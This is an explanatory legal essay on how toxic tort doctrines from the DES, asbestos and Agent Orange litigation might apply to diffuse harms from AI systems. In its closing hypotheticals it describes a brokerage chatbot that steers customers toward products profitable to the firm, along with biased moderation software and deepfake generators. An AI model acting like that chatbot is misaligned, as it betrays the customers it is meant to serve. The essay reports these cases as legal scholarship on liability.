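# Toxic tort causation doctrines as a model for diffuse AI harms

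## How the DES and asbestos cases dealt with unknown makers and delayed disease

Tort law lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. A toxic tort is a civil claim for injury from exposure to a harmful substance. Much of toxic tort law is American and grew out of three mass disputes of the late twentieth century: DES, a hormone drug for pregnant women; asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used as insulation; and Agent Orange, a herbicide that United States forces sprayed in Vietnam. People in all three disputes fell ill years or decades after exposure, and most could not prove in the usual way who had made them ill. Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems may raise similar difficulties where it affects many people, appears late and cannot be clearly traced to one developer. Whether the old doctrines could help with such harm depends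 on what the courts decided and on the facts that made those decisions workable.

A claimant must ordinarily show that the particular defendant's wrong more probably than not caused the injury. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the California opinion at the centre of the DES litigation, started from that rule. In dissent, Justice Richardson quoted a leading textbook's statement that the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are evenly balanced. A claimant therefore recovers everything with a 51 per cent case but nothing with a 50 per cent case. When a product caused the injury, the claimant must normally identify the company that made the specific item involved.

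### Delay and the time limit

Latency, the delay between exposure and the appearance of the injury, makes that proof much harder. The cancer in the DES cases took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (Wachtler, 1989), from New York's highest court, described two obstacles. The first is that memories fade, records disappear and witnesses die, so by the time a woman has a reason to ask who made her mother's pills, nobody can tell her. The second is the legal time limit for bringing a claim. New York had long counted it from exposure, so many DES claims expired before the claimant knew she was ill.

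The second obstacle, the time limit on suing, was easier to remove. In 1986 the New York legislature adopted a discovery rule for the latent effects of any substance, so the limit runs from the discovery of the injury. It also reopened, for one year, expired claims over DES, asbestos and three other substances. Drug companies challenged the reopening as unconstitutional, but Wachtler upheld it. One estimate was that it would bring about 800 DES suits. Courts elsewhere found many ways around the time limits (Page, 2019, *Write This Down*), but they were far more reluctant to relax the rule on causation. The difference is understandable, because a discovery rule gives a claimant more time to sue without settling whom she should sue.

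### DES and the unknown maker

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic oestrogen that British researchers invented in 1937 and never patented. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, allowed companies to sell it for preventing miscarriage from 1947, and a few years later stopped asking new makers for individual applications. Estimates of how many pregnant women took it run from 1.5 million, the low figure in Mosk's opinion, to six million, Page's upper bound. In 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst published the first report linking the drug to a rare cancer in these women's daughters, and within a year the FDA had ended its use in pregnancy. Richardson cited estimates that one to four daughters in a thousand developed vaginal cancer. A precancerous condition, adenosis, was far more common and required painful examinations twice a year.

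Judith Sindell had adenosis and had undergone surgery to remove a malignant bladder tumour. She could not identify the company that made the DES her mother took, because every company used the same formula, doctors commonly prescribed the drug by its generic name, and pharmacists dispensed whatever brand was in stock. The makers sold to wholesalers and kept no records of patients. Mosk put the number of makers at about 200; nine years later, Wachtler put it at about 300, with companies entering and leaving the market throughout. Lawyers call this problem of the unknown maker the "indeterminate defendant" problem, and because of it, plaintiffs lost nearly every DES case that reached judgment before 1980.

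The nearest precedent was Summers v. Tice, a 1948 California decision. Two hunters had carelessly fired in the claimant's direction, and one of them hit him in the eye. The hunters were equally likely to have fired that shot, so under the ordinary rule the claimant would have lost against both. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, and because neither could show that the shot was not his, each was liable for the whole loss.

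Sindell asked the court to treat the drug companies like the hunters in Summers. The companies replied that the burden of proof should shift only when defendants know more about the accident than the claimant does. Mosk disagreed, pointing out that the hunters had known no more than their victim. Wachtler later read Summers differently, as a way to make silent defendants talk. Mosk still declined to apply Summers because both possible culprits had been before the court in that case, whereas Sindell's appeal involved five companies out of 200. If every maker was equally likely to have supplied the pills, the chance that one of those five did was 2.5 per cent, and the real culprit would very probably escape liability.

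Two other theories failed. One holds people jointly liable when they act on a common plan, but the drug companies had only relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, as firms in most industries do. The other, industry-wide liability, came from a 1972 federal case about blasting caps, in which six manufacturers made up nearly the whole American industry and had left part of their safety work to a trade association. Mosk thought it unfair to extend that reasoning to 200 companies whose testing and labelling the government largely controlled.

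Mosk's solution relied on the companies' shares of the DES market. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six others had sold 90 per cent of the DES on the market. If she could prove that, there was only a 10 per cent chance that a suit against those firms would omit the one that made the pills. The court therefore held that a claimant who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the relevant market shifts the burden of proof to them. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company pays a part of the damages that matches its share of sales, unless it shows that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by proving that it entered the market only after Sindell's birth. The idea came from a 1978 article by Naomi Sheiner, a law student at Fordham University. She wanted claimants to sue makers of at least 75 to 80 per cent of the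 market, but Mosk declined to fix a figure.

He gave several reasons for departing from the ordinary rule. Between an innocent claimant and negligent makers, the makers should bear the loss. They had also played a large part in making the proof unavailable by selling a drug whose effects take years to appear. They could insure against the cost and spread it among their customers, and the prospect of paying would encourage them to test their products.

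The vote was four to three. Richardson objected that a company would now pay even where it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. He also argued, as later critics did, that a claimant who cannot identify the maker is oddly better off than one who can, because she may choose among many solvent companies, while the other can sue only one defendant, which may be bankrupt.

### What each maker pays

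*Sindell* did not decide who bears the share of a company that is missing or insolvent. Mosk (1988), writing for a unanimous court in *Brown v. Superior Court*, held that the claimant does. Each maker's liability is several, meaning that it owes only its own share.

Suppose three makers sold all the DES in a market and a claimant proves a loss of $1 million. The table shows what each maker owes her, what it owes if 1,000 women bring the same claim, and what it would have owed those women if every pharmacist had kept perfect records.

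| Maker | Share of sales | Owes on one claim | Owes on 1,000 claims | Would owe on 1,000 claims with perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $500 million | $500 million (500 claims in full) |
| B | 30% | $300,000 | $300 million | $300 million (300 claims in full) |
| C | 20% | $200,000 | $200 million | $200 million (200 claims in full) |

If B is insolvent, the claimant collects only $700,000 of her $1 million. Under joint liability, the rule for the two hunters, she could have collected the full amount from A or from C, and C might then have paid five times its share. The claimants in *Brown* suggested a compromise that would increase the solvent makers' shares to cover B's, so that A would pay about $714,000 and C about $286,000. Mosk rejected that too, because it would still make companies pay for pills they had not sold.

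In any single case, the company that made the pills pays too little, and the other two pay for an injury they did not cause. These errors cancel only when many claims are added together, which is why the last two columns of the table agree. Mosk took this argument from Sheiner and conceded that the match would never be exact.

It also assumes that the product is interchangeable ("fungible" in legal terms), carrying the same risk whoever made it. DES met this condition. If A's pills had been half as dangerous as the others, A would have caused a third of the injuries while paying for half of them. A's payments would match the harm it caused only if a court could measure the difference in risk and adjust the shares for it.

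### Four other courts, four other answers

Courts that liked the idea disagreed on its details. Washington presumed that all makers before the court had equal shares and let each prove that its real share was smaller. In the example, each maker would start at a third. If C proved that its share was 20 per cent and the others proved nothing, A and B would owe 40 per cent each. Wisconsin thought market shares too hard to prove and told juries to divide the damages according to how much risk each company had created.

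New York went furthest. With nearly 500 cases pending, Wachtler wanted a rule that trial courts could administer. He measured market shares nationally because California's attempts to measure smaller markets had led to years of litigation, and because many New York claimants' mothers had taken the drug in other states. He accepted that companies' payments would no longer match the harm each had done in New York. Instead, he based each company's liability on its overall culpability, measured by the risk it had created for the public at large.

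Wachtler concluded from this, as no earlier court had, that a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy cannot avoid liability by proving that the claimant's mother took another company's pill. If C made only red tablets and the mother clearly remembers white ones, C leaves the case in California but still owes $200,000 in New York. Wachtler regarded the colour of a tablet as luck that had no bearing on how badly its maker had behaved. Judge Mollen agreed with using the national market, but he would have released such a maker and held the remaining ones jointly liable for the whole loss.

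The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected market-share liability altogether in Smith v. Eli Lilly (1990), mainly on practical grounds. By one count, 81 companies could have made the tablets that Sandra Smith's mother took, and Smith had not named 63 of them. A trial judge in Los Angeles had spent more than four weeks on the DES market and concluded that the sales figures did not exist. The Illinois court feared that juries would invent percentages, and it thought that a change of this size belonged to the legislature. In New York, Chief Judge Wachtler had drawn the opposite lesson from California's experience, noting that national figures were eventually compiled, whereas the Illinois judges saw years of expense that produced unreliable numbers.

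The practical dispute reflects a disagreement about what the makers are paying for. A company with a tenth of the market probably did not injure any given claimant, so many scholars conclude that it pays for having created a risk and that market-share liability replaces the ordinary causation rule. Geistfeld argues in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* that the ordinary rule still applies. The claimant proves, on the ordinary standard, that the group of defendants caused her injury, just as the man in *Summers* proved that one of the two hunters had shot him. Market shares then limit what each member of the group must pay. If Geistfeld is right, courts that accept *Summers* have little reason to call *Sindell* a radical change. His account fits California's rule better than New York's, which keeps a company liable even after it has proved that it did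 not cause the injury.

### Asbestos: many products, many exposures

Asbestos claimants faced a different problem. A shipyard worker could often name several of the asbestos products he had worked near, but he had breathed dust from many of them over his career, and nobody could tell which fibres had started his cancer. The products also contained different types and amounts of fibre, so they were not interchangeable.

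In asbestos cases, many American courts apply a threshold test of "frequency, regularity, and proximity", which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania traces to a 1986 federal appeals decision, Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning. The claimant needs evidence that he was regularly exposed to a company's specific product, over an extended period, near where he actually worked. This evidence often comes from former coworkers. The test screens out companies with a trivial connection to the illness, but it leaves open how much a claimant must prove about the biology of his disease.

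In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc*, Baxter (1997) considered for the Supreme Court of California whether a claimant must show that a particular company's asbestos fibres began his cancer. Charles Rutherford had worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where a colleague described heavy asbestos dust, and he died of lung cancer in 1988. Owens-Illinois had made one of the insulation products used there. Its own medical expert agreed that each exposure adds to the risk, though he thought a very light one insignificant beside heavy ones. Baxter held that the claimant need not show whose fibres began the cancer, but must show, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the company's product was a substantial factor in contributing to his risk of developing the disease. Willhite (2016), in *Davis v. Honeywell International Inc*, quotes the test in terms of dose, requiring that the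 product contributed substantially to the total amount of asbestos the person breathed in or swallowed.

Because this test gave claimants a workable way to prove their case, Baxter saw no need to shift the burden of proof as in Summers. But a small contributor can still owe more than its share of the fault. The jury in Rutherford's case assigned 1.2 per cent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, 2.5 per cent to Rutherford himself, who had smoked for decades, and the rest to other manufacturers and employers. Nearly all the other defendants had settled before the second phase of the trial. California limits each defendant to its own share of damages for pain and grief but keeps joint liability for financial losses. The final judgment against Owens-Illinois was $2,160 for pain and grief and $177,047 for financial losses. A DES maker with 1.2 per cent of the market would have owed 1.2 per cent of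 both kinds of damages.

English judges also relaxed the rules of proof and then had to choose between the same two ways of dividing damages. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), men who had worked for several negligent employers had developed mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Medical evidence could not show whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed recovery from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, it held that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Victims and their families therefore bore the loss from insolvent employers, as DES claimants do under *Brown*. Parliament reversed that result within months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which applies only to mesothelioma, allows a victim to recover the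 whole loss from any one responsible employer, which must then pursue the others for their shares.

### How far American states accept market-share liability

American courts split roughly evenly on market share liability in DES cases. Geistfeld cites a 2005 count in which no more than twenty jurisdictions had decided the question and nine of them had rejected the theory. Outside DES, claimants have nearly always lost. The fullest recent list of decisions, which runs to June 2026, is Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*. The firm defends manufacturers and welcomes the trend, but "demise" is too strong for the DES decisions, since the list reports no overruling of *Sindell* in California or *Hymowitz* in New York. It does document a long series of refusals to extend those decisions to other products and harms, including cigarettes, high-fructose corn syrup, robocalls,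 hydraulic hose and, repeatedly, asbestos. It reports no law on the subject in eleven states.

Some legislatures have stepped in, mostly against claimants. Georgia bars the theory by name in suits against manufacturers, and an Alabama statute requires proof that the defendant made or sold the particular product that caused the harm. After Wisconsin's highest court extended its risk-based version of the theory in 2005, the legislature passed a narrow statute. It allows a claim only as a last resort, only for chemically and physically identical products without distinctive labels, and only against makers that together account for at least 80 per cent of the market. Page, who wants states to pass statutes that help claimants, suggests that goods 3D-printed by different companies from identical blueprints might still qualify.

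The clearest success for market-share liability since 2010 came in New Hampshire, where the state supreme court in 2015 allowed the state to use the theory against Exxon Mobil over MTBE, a petrol additive. Fuel from many suppliers had been mixed before it reached the ground, so no test could separate one company's additive from another's. According to Reed Smith, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the theory in June 2026 in a suit against the makers of "ultra-processed" foods, because the foods were not interchangeable and a claimant could hardly bring most of such a varied market into one case.

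## How the Agent Orange and asbestos cases dealt with unknown victims and mass claims

Courts that apply market-share liability assume that the product made the claimant ill and decide only which companies pay. They could assume this in the DES cases because the daughters' cancer almost never occurred in women whose mothers had not taken the drug. But most diseases have several causes, and a person who develops lung cancer after exposure to a chemical might have developed it anyway. Lawyers use the term "indeterminate plaintiff" problem, or unknown victim problem, for cases where a product demonstrably injured some members of a group but nobody can tell which ones.

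### From relative risk to the probability of causation

American courts distinguish general causation, meaning that an exposure can cause the type of injury claimed, from specific causation, meaning that the exposure caused this claimant's injury. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, can often establish general causation, but it provides only a probability of specific causation. Lawyers usually derive that probability from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of injury among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

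Suppose that 200 members of an exposed group would normally develop an illness, but 300 do. The relative risk is 300/200, or 1.5. The exposure accounts for 100 of the 300 illnesses, so if nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the probability that it caused any particular illness is 100/300, or one third. The same steps work for any numbers. If N illnesses are expected, the observed number is RR × N and the excess is (RR − 1) × N. Dividing the excess by the observed number gives:

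Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If 600 people fall ill instead of 300, the relative risk is 3 and the probability is two thirds.

Under this formula, the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule requires a relative risk above 2. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 300 patients lose, although the exposure made 100 of them ill. At 3, all 600 win, including the 200 who would have fallen ill anyway. Near the threshold, small uncertainties in the data can decide the outcome. *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (Weinstein, 1984), the trial judge's opinion, gives the example of a study that puts the increase in disease somewhere between 80 and 120 per cent. Different juries could interpret that evidence in much the same way and still reach opposite verdicts. Some courts do not accept statistics alone at any relative risk and also require evidence particular to the claimant.

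The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the formula can understate causation. It counts only extra illnesses, but an exposure can also make an illness start earlier. Suppose the exposure in the first example caused 100 new illnesses and also brought on the other 200 ten years early. It would then have harmed all 300 patients, but the formula would still give one third. The 200 would presumably deserve smaller damages, since they would have become ill ten years later anyway. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* follows Greenland in concluding that a claimant does not need a relative risk above 2, except under restrictive biological assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for important diseases.

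A post on the legal blog Tortini, *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), disputes how much this matters in practice, because researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after first exposure. That would reveal a burst of early cases, but it could miss a steady shift in which cases moving in from an older age band replace those that have moved to a younger one. A relative risk below 2 is therefore weaker evidence against a claimant than the formula suggests.

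### Rosenberg's proposal

The Harvard law professor David Rosenberg wanted courts to abandon the more-likely-than-not threshold for mass exposures. In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg (1984) argued that this rule often makes causation impossible to prove, and that the cost of fighting each case separately deters lawyers from taking such claims. He proposed proportional liability, under which a defendant pays each claimant's full loss multiplied by the probability that it caused that loss. Courts would also decide the whole exposed group's claims together, since the evidence concerns the group. If each patient's loss is $1 million, proportional liability gives the following results in the two examples.

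| | 200 expected, 300 observed | 200 expected, 600 observed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 3 |
| Probability of causation | One third | Two thirds |
| Loss caused by the exposure | $100 million | $400 million |
| Ordinary rule, each patient | $0 | $1 million |
| Ordinary rule, total | $0 | $600 million |
| Proportional liability, each patient | About $333,000 | About $667,000 |
| Proportional liability, total | $100 million | $400 million |

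Only proportional liability makes the defendant's damages equal the harm it caused, and Rosenberg's claim about deterrence depends on this. Under the ordinary rule, a company in the first example that could prevent all 100 extra illnesses for $10 million would save nothing in damages by doing so. In the second example, a company could cut its damages from $600 million to zero by reducing the extra illnesses from 400 to 200, and would then have no financial reason to prevent the rest. Rosenberg (1996), in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, still regarded deterrence as the strongest argument for deciding such claims collectively.

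The obvious objection to his scheme is that it pays people the defendant did not injure. In the first example, two thirds of the $100 million goes to the 200 patients who would have fallen ill anyway, and the 100 real victims recover only a third of their losses. Gifford (2006) adds an institutional objection. Workers' compensation, the statutory insurance for injuries at work, also pays without traditional proof of fault and individual causation, but legislation specifies who may claim and for what. Judges who dropped the causation requirement from ordinary tort law set no comparable limits.

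Rosenberg's partial answer was that evidence about an individual, such as a doctor's opinion on what caused a tumour, is itself an inference from what usually happens. Ordinary trials therefore also compensate some uninjured people, though no one counts them. In the second example, uninjured patients receive $200 million under the ordinary rule, more than they would receive under his scheme. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the harm it did to a particular person. That critic cares who receives the money, and the deterrence argument concerns only how much the defendant pays.

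The scheme works only with a reliable estimate of the extra illnesses. A judge in the Agent Orange litigation took up Rosenberg's ideas within months, but the litigation never produced such an estimate.

### Agent Orange: a settlement without proof

Agent Orange was a mixture of two weedkillers, one of which contained traces of dioxin, a toxic by-product of its manufacture. In July 1978 a Vietnam veteran, Paul Reutershan, sued several of the companies that made it. After he died, his estate expanded the suit in January 1979 into a class action, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of a group and the result binds every member who does not opt out. The class eventually covered American, Australian and New Zealand veterans and their families, and attracted about 240,000 claimants.

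The veterans' case was weak at almost every point, as the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained in *In Re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987). The military had mixed different companies' supplies in identical, unlabelled barrels, so no veteran could identify the maker. Some companies' herbicide contained much more dioxin than others', so the product, unlike DES, was not interchangeable. All the illnesses also occur in people who never encountered the herbicide. Most damagingly, government studies had found no higher rate of the relevant diseases in veterans than in other groups, which left general causation in doubt. The companies could also invoke the military contractor defence, which protects firms that supply what the government ordered when the government knows the dangers as well as they do.

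On 7 May 1984, the day jury selection was due to begin, the companies agreed to pay $180 million. Judge Jack Weinstein then had to decide whether the settlement was fair, which meant estimating what the veterans might win at trial. If the maker of the herbicide that injured a veteran was unknown, he would have held jointly liable each company that knew or should have known of the danger and had not warned the government. A company could avoid liability by proving that its own herbicide could not have caused the injury.

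Weinstein illustrated the problem of the unknown victim with an example. Ten manufacturers sell a product to which ten million people are exposed. Doctors would expect 1,000 cancers of one type in that population without the product, but 1,100 appear. Each patient has only a 9 per cent chance of being one of the extra 100, so all 1,100 would lose if they sued separately. A federal court in Utah had recently shifted the burden of proof to the government in a case about fallout from nuclear tests. Weinstein thought this favoured plaintiffs too much. A defendant can't disprove causation in an individual case any more than the patient can prove it, so it would have to pay for all 1,100 cancers.

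He preferred a single judgment for the class. At $1 million per cancer, the makers would owe $100 million for the 100 extra cases, and each of the 1,100 patients would receive about $91,000. The makers would divide the damages according to the harm each had probably done, so a company with 20 per cent of production and an unusually toxic product might pay 60 per cent. The court would first check that the excess was too large to be explained by chance. With 1,000 expected cases the standard deviation is about 32, and courts often look for an excess of two standard deviations, or about 63 cases. The court might therefore award nothing for an excess of 50 cases, but it would award damages for all 100 in this example.

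Weinstein's nearest precedents came from employment discrimination. When an employer has unlawfully passed over more people than it had promotions to offer, some courts calculate the total lost pay and divide it among them, without deciding who would have been promoted. But Weinstein conceded that apparently no court had applied such a plan to a mass exposure, except perhaps in a settlement. He also put less weight on deterrence than Rosenberg did, calling it a by-product of tort law that could not justify private lawsuits by itself.

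The payments to veterans did not follow his formula either. Nobody had estimated how many illnesses Agent Orange caused, so there was no probability to multiply each veteran's loss by. The fund instead paid up to $12,000 each to totally disabled veterans who had served in sprayed areas, and smaller sums to the survivors of veterans who had died. Claimants had to show that the disability or death was not mainly caused by an accident or wound, but they did not have to show that Agent Orange caused it. About 52,000 people shared $196.5 million in cash, an average of roughly $3,800, and another $71.3 million went mostly to organisations that helped veterans' families. The Second Circuit approved the settlement and described it as essentially a payment of nuisance value.

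Veterans who had opted out of the class pursued 287 cases and received nothing. Weinstein dismissed their claims because they could not prove that Agent Orange had caused their illnesses or who had made it, and because the contractor defence protected the companies anyway. Writing for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, he acknowledged that many veterans deserved help from the government, but said that they "cannot obtain aid through this suit against private corporations." The appeals court upheld the dismissals because of the contractor defence. The veterans who stayed in the class were therefore paid for claims that Weinstein thought would fail at trial.

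Illnesses that appeared years later undid part of the settlement. It covered people who were not yet ill, but the fund paid only for death or disability up to the end of 1994. Joe Isaacson learned in 1996 that he had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and Daniel Stephenson learned in 1998 that he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Weinstein held that the settlement barred their claims. The Second Circuit reversed him in *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co* (2001). It held that the settlement did not bind the two men because its negotiators had given up the claims of people like them for nothing in return, and so had not adequately represented them. In 2003 the Supreme Court split evenly on Stephenson's case, which left the ruling in his favour standing.

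It gave the two men only a chance to sue. In the Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008), they and 14 other sets of claimants lost because of the contractor defence. The Supreme Court declined to review the litigation in 2009, according to *Thirty Years of Agent Orange Litigation* (Majkowski and Aiosa, 2010), a history by defence lawyers. The lawsuits ended after three decades without a trial on whether Agent Orange made any veteran ill.

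### A presumption in place of proof

By then Congress had passed the *Agent Orange Act of 1991*, which presumes that a listed disease in a veteran who served in Vietnam is connected to military service. The veteran therefore qualifies for disability benefits without proving what caused the disease. The original list contained non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, most soft-tissue sarcomas and chloracne, a skin disease. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must add a disease when the credible evidence for an association with herbicides at least equals the evidence against it, taking account of regular reviews by the National Academy of Sciences.

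This standard is easier to meet than the one in court. Evenly balanced evidence is enough, though it would defeat a tort claim, and the evidence need only show a statistical association between the herbicide and the disease. *Five Decades of VA Service Connection Presumptions* (2022), by the veterans' legal organisation NVLSP, found that Congress and the VA have typically used this test for other military hazards too, though officials sometimes tried to keep diseases off the lists by demanding proof of cause. The current list, in the VA's *Agent Orange exposure and disability compensation*, has 19 entries, including type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and the cancers that Stephenson and Isaacson developed.

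The government could accept such a low standard partly because it was paying its own veterans and wasn't blaming anyone. The Act meets Gifford's demand for limits by specifying the diseases and the places and dates of service. But taxpayers bear the cost, so the makers of a harmful product have no incentive from the Act to improve it.

### Limits on settling and trying claims together

Rosenberg and Weinstein both depended on aggregation, which means deciding or settling many people's claims together. The Supreme Court made that harder in two 1990s asbestos cases, and the appeals court relied on both in *Stephenson*. *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a proposed settlement for a huge class that included people already ill from asbestos and people who had only been exposed to it. The Court rejected the class because the two groups' interests conflicted. Sick people want generous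 payments now, while healthy people want a fund that will keep its value until they need it. The Court also doubted that newspaper or television notices could help people without symptoms decide whether to opt out, since they might not even know they had been exposed.

In Ortiz v. Fibreboard (1999), the parties tried to prevent claimants from opting out by treating the available money as a limited fund that everyone had to share. The Court objected that the parties had set the limit in their settlement, without independent proof that no more money existed. It added that present and future claimants need separate subclasses with their own lawyers.

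These requirements protect people like Stephenson, but they also make settlement less attractive to defendants. When Weinstein dismissed an earlier group of late claimants, he had warned that companies will not settle class actions unless they can fix the limits of their liability. In a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research organisation, Powell likewise considers class-wide settlement of mass torts "more daunting" since Amchem, Ortiz and Stephenson. Settlement is especially difficult when a disease has a long latency, because most of the eventual claimants may be healthy when the parties negotiate.

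In Cimino v. Raymark Industries, a federal judge in Texas tried to resolve about 2,300 asbestos claims together. He sorted them by disease, held jury trials on damages for a sample of 160, and planned to give the remaining claimants the average award for their disease. A federal appeals court rejected the plan in 1998 because Texas law required proof of causation and damages for each person, and the Constitution entitled the defendants to have a jury decide those issues. Sampling may well have produced an accurate total, but the court held that each claim still required individual proof.

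Asbestos companies increasingly turned to bankruptcy. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos maker, filed in 1982, and its reorganisation created a trust to pay present and future victims. Congress wrote the method into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. The company funds a trust, and the court sends all asbestos claims to it and bars suits against the company. At least 75 per cent of the current claimants who vote must agree, and a separate representative, which Amchem lacked, negotiates for people who have not yet fallen ill.

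A claimant typically sends the trust medical records and evidence of exposure to the company's products, and is paid without a trial. The trust sets a sum for each disease, but many trusts pay only a fraction of it to save money for later victims. The Manville trust reduced its payments to 10 per cent of the set sum in 1995 and 5 per cent in 2001. The statute applies only to asbestos. In Harrington v. Purdue Pharma (2024), a case about opioid painkillers, the Supreme Court refused to let a bankruptcy plan give similar protection to a company's owners without the claimants' consent.

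A person who sues a company that is not bankrupt over a toxic exposure must still prove both general and specific causation individually. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025), published by a firm that advises manufacturers, describes two 2025 examples from the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Both claimants had worked on the clean-up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In Ruffin v. BP, a man with prostate cancer lost on general causation because his expert could not link any specific chemical in his exposure to that disease. The court did relax one requirement by allowing experts to rely on epidemiological studies instead of stating the exact dose at which a chemical becomes harmful. In Williams v. BP, a man with chronic sinus disease lost on specific causation because the court found both of his experts' opinions inadmissible.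 The court therefore never considered whether the spill could cause his illness.

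## The case for using these doctrines for AI harms

Neither of the Deepwater Horizon workers could prove that the oil spill had made him ill. Several legal scholars expect victims of diffuse AI harms to have similar gaps in their evidence, and they want courts and legislatures to fill those gaps with doctrines from toxic tort law. A diffuse AI harm reaches many people, often appears late, and is hard to trace to one developer or one output. Which doctrine might help depends on what the victim cannot find out.

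Sometimes a victim cannot identify the developer. A woman who finds fake sexual images of herself online may be sure that someone made them with an AI image generator but unable to tell which company's. She is in much the same position as the DES daughters. In other cases the developer is known, but no individual can show that its system harmed her. If a bank's software is biased against applicants from one ethnic group, unbiased software would still have refused some of them, and a rejected applicant may never learn whether she would have been one of them.

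People harmed by AI can lack proof both that a product made them ill and of which company's product did so, as the Agent Orange veterans did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that 0.07 per cent of the chatbot's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calculates that this is about 630,000 people. The figure does not show how many of them would have become ill without a chatbot, and a patient who had used two companies' chatbots could not easily tell which one contributed.

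### Market shares for an unknown developer

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes market-share liability for cases where the claimant cannot identify the developer. Under this rule, which comes from *Sindell*, each maker pays according to its share of sales. Lior thinks tort law is flexible enough to deal with AI, as it was with the car. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) similarly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that conventional tort principles can resolve many of the problems AI seems to pose.

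Lior's first reason is that a few giant technology companies, most of them American, dominate the industry. A claimant who sued half a dozen AI developers might therefore cover most of the market. That would ease a difficulty that counted against Sandra Smith in Illinois, whose suit left out most of the possible makers. Lior also points out that different companies' systems are similar because they rely on machine learning and large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

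Her other main reason is that some AI harms may surface only years after the system was used. She gives the examples of gene editing with AI assistance and certain harms from facial recognition. Suppose a clinic uses AI software to plan a change to a patient's DNA, and the patient falls ill ten years later. By then the clinic may have no record of which company's software it used, much as pharmacists had no record of whose DES they had dispensed.

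Lior expects market-share liability to make such gaps rarer, because it would encourage companies to document and track their products. The incentive depends on which version of the rule a court adopts, because records showing that another company's product was involved would clear a company in California but not in New York.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to keep test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could draw conclusions against it. Six years would be too short for a disease that appears as slowly as the DES cancers did.

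Lior argues from fairness that all AI companies bear some responsibility when a flawed product reaches the public, because they learn from each other's experience and work to the same safety standards. In *Sindell*, Mosk rejected a similar argument for making every company liable for the whole loss, but market-share liability places a smaller burden on each company. Lior acknowledges that courts have rarely applied it beyond DES. Her proposal is also brief, and she does not explain how a court would define the market or measure the shares.

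A court could instead encourage companies to build products whose output can be traced. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes treating an image generator as defective if it lets people easily create untraceable sexual images of identifiable individuals. Victims of sexual deepfakes can seldom find the person who made them, who usually could not pay damages anyway, and a federal statute, Section 230, protects the platforms that host the images. The paper answers the objection that a user made the image by comparing the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it.

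Some companies can already trace their output. Synthesia, which sells an AI video generator, keeps a record of every video and adds a watermark with information about its origin. DES left no comparable mark in the body, but a victim could use a watermark that survived copying to identify whose tool was responsible, and would not need to rely on market shares.

### Dividing damages among possible victims

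Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, made the fullest argument about unknown victims in a 2026 article on class actions over AI. He uses the term "probabilistic wrong" for a case in which statistics show that an AI system harmed some members of a group but nobody can establish which ones.

One of his examples is a video platform whose moderation software rejects Black creators' videos about 20 per cent more often than similar videos by other people. If a fair system would have rejected 100 of their videos, this one rejects 120, so bias accounts for a sixth of the rejections. Running all 120 through a fair system may not identify the 20 rejected because of bias, since engineers can often build several systems that are equally accurate and equally fair overall but disagree about particular videos. If one of these systems accepts a video and another rejects it, there is no single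 answer to what would have happened without the bias.

The example is loosely based on Newman v. Google, in which a federal court in California gave creators six chances to state a claim before dismissing the case in 2023. The judge found it plausible that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but said the allegations did not come close to suggesting that this had happened to these creators.

The other source of uncertainty is that one model can give the same person different answers. Developers add some randomness to chatbots because it seems to improve their responses. When a reporter from The Markup, a news organisation, asked a New York City chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, it answered yes, but it answered no to all ten colleagues who asked the same question.

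Wilf-Townsend applies this to a brokerage firm whose chatbot recommends investments. The law requires the firm to act in its customers' interests, but the chatbot too often recommends the products that earn the firm the most. It recommended them to 5,000 customers, while market surveys and experts indicate that an honest chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000. Nobody can identify the extra 1,000, because an honest chatbot would also have recommended these products to some customers, and a second conversation with the same customer might have ended differently.

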